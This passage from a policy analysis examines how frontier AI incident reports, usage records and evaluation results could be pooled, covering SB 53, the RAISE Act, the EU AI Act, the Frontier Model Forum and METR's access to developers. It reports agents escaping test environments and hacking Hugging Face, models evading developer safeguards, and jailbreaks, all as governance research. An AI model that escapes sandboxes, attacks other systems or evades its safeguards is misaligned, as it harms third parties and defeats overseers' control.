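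A leak could cost far more than the annual budget. If 100,000 customers each won €200 in compensation, the total would be €20 million, or 20 times the yearly cost of the hypothetical test set described earlier. Under the GDPR, if the operator and the body are both responsible for a breach, a customer harmed by it can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. Their contract should set those shares and require insurance. Trustees who breach their duties may have to cover a loss with their own money, which will deter good candidates unless the deed and an insurer protect them. The law often protects regulators from damages claims if they acted in good faith, so customers harmed by a regulator's mistake may recover less.

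Another way to settle responsibility is to assign it to a body that can afford to pay damages. In February 2026 the British government made NHS England legally liable for the family doctors' data that UK Biobank's researchers would use, according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026). Patients can therefore sue NHS England, which gives it a strong reason to insist on security. Individuals who misuse data can also be liable. After the Xianyu listings, the ICO began looking into whether someone outside UK Biobank had committed a criminal offence.

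A body that runs out of money may come under pressure to sell its data. The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. A non-profit led by its co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, bought most of the business for $305 million and promised to honour the existing privacy policies, but customers had no vote on the buyer. A pooling body's founding documents should rule out such a sale and name a successor with the same purpose. A public regulator faces less of this risk, because the legislature that abolishes it can transfer its records and duties to a replacement, as France did when ANJ took over from ARJEL in 2020.

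If there is no suitable successor, the body should delete the records and have an outside auditor confirm the deletion. Nobody can recheck old scores once the records are gone, so the body could first leave one sealed copy with an archive for a fixed period, perhaps two years, to settle disputes. It can publish its code, data dictionary and aggregate results permanently. The hidden accounts should stay hidden even after the last test, because the customers in them never agreed to publication.

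## How these options apply to frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose models. Like betting operators that build their own detection systems, each controls its product and holds most of the evidence about how it behaves. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what outsiders can't see, including users' conversations, incident reports and internal test scores. Governments, an industry body and a research institute have each begun to collect some of this information, but nobody appears to have set up a data trust for it.

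### What developers would pool

Four kinds of record matter most. Several examples below involve agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves.

| Record | Example | What an evaluator could learn | Danger in sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | An agent escapes a test environment and attacks another company | Which safeguards failed, and whether other models get past them too | Shows attackers a weakness that nobody has repaired |
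| Usage record | A month of a coding agent's actions | How often a behaviour occurs in ordinary work | Exposes users' private and business information |
| Misuse case | A customer uses a model to write malware | Whether the same method works on several developers' models | Spreads the method, or a false accusation |
| Evaluation result | An unreleased model's score on a hacking test | How models compare under the same conditions | Tells rivals what is coming |

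A pool of gambling data could draw on dozens of operators, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so pooled totals do little to hide each company's record. If three developers had two incidents between them, a developer that had none would know that the other two accounted for both.

Serious events are also rare. If an agent does something dangerous once in a million tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 0.1% chance of catching it. By the rule used earlier for fatal crashes, showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tasks without an event. Usage records are the most likely source of that many tasks, but someone still has to notice the events, so a developer with better monitoring will report more of them.

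A jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) may work on several models until their developers fix them, so a body that pools data on AI systems would have to warn developers before publishing. A betting account, by contrast, is of little use to a criminal who wants to attack a bookmaker.

Public databases avoid these problems by relying on information that is already public. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared two of them in May 2024. The AI Incident Database had 657 incidents and the AIAAIC Repository had 905, but only six of their data fields matched. Four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and its main sources were news outlets. A near miss inside a company would rarely appear in either database.

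### Compulsory reports in California, New York and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises as model tampering that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that materialises, loss of control that causes injury or major damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

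New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but has not yet taken effect. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations poses such risk.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Safety incidents, in terms close to California's | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures |
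| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days for the first report |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | Yes, since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
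| Sharing and combining | The state may pass reports to the federal government and appropriate state agencies | The office will publish annual reports; the Act creates no joint collection with other states | The AI Office receives reports from all covered developers; the EU may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement |

Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

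SB 53's definition soon proved too narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, so they exclude most near misses. Evaluators need records of near misses most, because near misses are more common than disasters and often involve the same weaknesses.

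OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law after its own cybersecurity incidents (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, also recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. In November, the state's own advisers recommended wider reporting, compulsory outside testing and a power to order shutdowns, but these recommendations are not law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere.

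The public will learn little from the reports California already receives. *SB 53* exempts them from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must issue anonymised, aggregated information every year, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first deadline. With so few developers, the office may have to leave out most of the detail to keep them anonymous.

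A developer may also calculate that not reporting is cheaper. McGuireWoods (2025) puts California's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reporting also carries risk, as California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena after the Hugging Face attack.

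A national collection could in theory be built through a federal reporting rule, which California's emergency office may accept in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. But Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes the president's current framework as self-regulatory.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate models, and worrying new capabilities.

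The Forum has published little about how often its members use the agreement. The clearest example came in April 2026, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of theirs without permission. The companies limited what they exchanged because they were unsure what competition law allowed.

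AI developers can each avoid a loss by sharing signs of copying or a jailbreak that works on all their models, much as lenders do by joining credit registers. They have much less to gain from giving rivals a record of their own model's misconduct. The agreement can speed up repairs, but outsiders can't use it to find out whose model is safest, and a developer outside the Forum may get no warning.

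### METR's work inside AI companies

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, comes closest to the research-institute option. For one report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the reasoning those models write as they work. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR published, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. PARTS has a similar arrangement with carmakers.

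METR's most detailed work so far covers a single company, Anthropic. METR examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research, which matters because AI that improves its successors could advance faster than people can check it. Over 11 weeks, a small METR team interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times and studied data on computing power, test scores and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

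METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company explains in the report that it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

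#### What a reader can conclude

Readers can reasonably believe that informed outsiders examined the evidence and judged that progress had sped up, but they can't check how those outsiders weighed the redacted part. This matters because the published measurement varies widely with the method. Different ways of analysing the index give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The report provides little information about how fast other companies are improving, because METR had no comparable access to them for this study.

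Access changed what the public knew. In its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Brinsa adds that Anthropic thought its central estimate more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the company was to a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

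The terms of access affect how far readers can rely on a favourable finding. Anthropic could veto publication of an October review of a different part of the August report, though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, record that it made no redactions. If half of an evaluator's reviews were critical and the company vetoed half of those, only a third of the published reviews would be critical, and readers wouldn't know that any were missing. A right to redact evidence does less damage, provided the evaluator can still publish its conclusion and disclose the redactions.

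METR has published criticism under such arrangements. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. But METR depends on companies for access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises "employee-like access" and argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Neither measure gives an evaluator the right to return after a harsh report.

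Someone with legal powers could check the redacted evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. California has recently passed laws on independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, though a register alone wouldn't give an auditor access to a company's secrets.

Even with full access, an institute would struggle to combine several companies' records. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify or disprove. Cotra also sees no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. The institute would need agreed measures before it could use the pooled records to rank companies.

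Such a pool would attract thieves. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a body holding results from four competitors' unreleased models would have much more to lose.

### The government institutes' joint tests

Governments have also tested models together without pooling any company's records. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The network's name now refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety.

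The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a first trial on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Small differences in method changed the results.

Singapore led a second exercise, published in June 2025, with partners including Japan, Kenya and France. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The institutes shared more than 6,000 translated prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in languages other than English, and resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest area.

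Small gaps between languages should be read with caution. If the prompts were spread evenly, each language had about 130 in each of the five categories, so a 90% safe-response rate in one category would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The institutes also found that an AI model used as a judge sometimes disagreed with human reviewers. Suppose 20% of answers are unsafe in both English and Telugu, but the judge misses 10% of the unsafe English answers and 30% of the unsafe Telugu ones. The measured rates would be 18% for English and 14% for Telugu, wrongly making Telugu look safer.

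A third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents for fraud, hacking ability and leaks of sensitive information. It focused on how to run such tests, because the test settings can affect the results as much as the model does. For example, an agent with a 30% chance of completing a hacking task in one attempt has an 83% chance of completing it at least once in five independent attempts.

These exercises use the easier approach suggested earlier for gambling regulators, in which each country runs the same test and shares the scores. Because the prompts contain no customer records, the exercises avoid most privacy and export problems but can't show how often a model misbehaves in real use. Testers who can access only public models also learn nothing about the stronger ones that companies keep in-house.

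### Tiered access to usage records

Several proposals would open usage records in stages. A workable version might publish totals, let approved researchers run queries in a secure environment, and reserve full transcripts for a regulator or an evaluator investigating a specific incident. Strauss and colleagues want researchers to have structured access to the logs of AI systems in use, and think companies will need legal protection to provide it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international monitoring body that would begin with public evidence, such as conversations users post online. Government AI institutes would connect it to data that companies keep private, and cloud providers would share signs that an AI system was making unexpected connections or copying itself. The paper argues for funding from outside the industry, so that the monitored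 companies couldn't withdraw it.

Privacy is harder to protect here than with betting accounts. Replacing a username with a code doesn't remove the illness, employer or child's name the user typed into a conversation. Copies can also end up with people the user never expected. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order for OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it over copyright. Publishing only incident counts would help, but the noise that differential privacy adds could obscure a count of two or three.

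Shared warnings about users could do more harm. Suppose 10 of a million account holders are planning something dangerous, and a detector has 99% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. It would flag nearly all 10, along with about 1,000 innocent people. If every developer blocked anyone flagged by another, those 1,000 people would lose access to all the leading models. Developers can reduce this risk by sharing the attacker's method instead of the account holder's identity, and by having a person review each case before blocking anyone.

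Competition between developers is a separate concern. Usage records show which businesses buy a model and what they use it for, and a researcher who later joined a rival would remember some of this. An independent host could remove most of that risk by running approved queries and releasing only the answers. Smaller developers might also find that the largest companies had designed the format around their own systems, so they would need a say in the rules.

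### Whether a common dataset exists

No body is known to hold a common dataset of incidents, usage and test results that covers the main developers and several countries. The EU's AI Office has the best legal position, because it can collect serious-incident reports from every covered developer on behalf of 27 countries. But those reports are confidential and don't include the volume of use needed to calculate an incident rate. METR has had inside access to four companies, but they decide what it may publish. The Forum's members exchange warnings, but this doesn't create a shared test.

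Adding the official reports together would also count some incidents more than once. One escaped agent could lead to separate reports in California, New York and the EU, just as two banks once reported the same derivative to separate databases. A shared identifier for each incident would solve that, and the authorities could adopt one without sharing confidential details. They would still have to agree on what counts as an incident, since an attack like the one on Hugging Face could qualify under the EU's code, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but fall below California's threshold.
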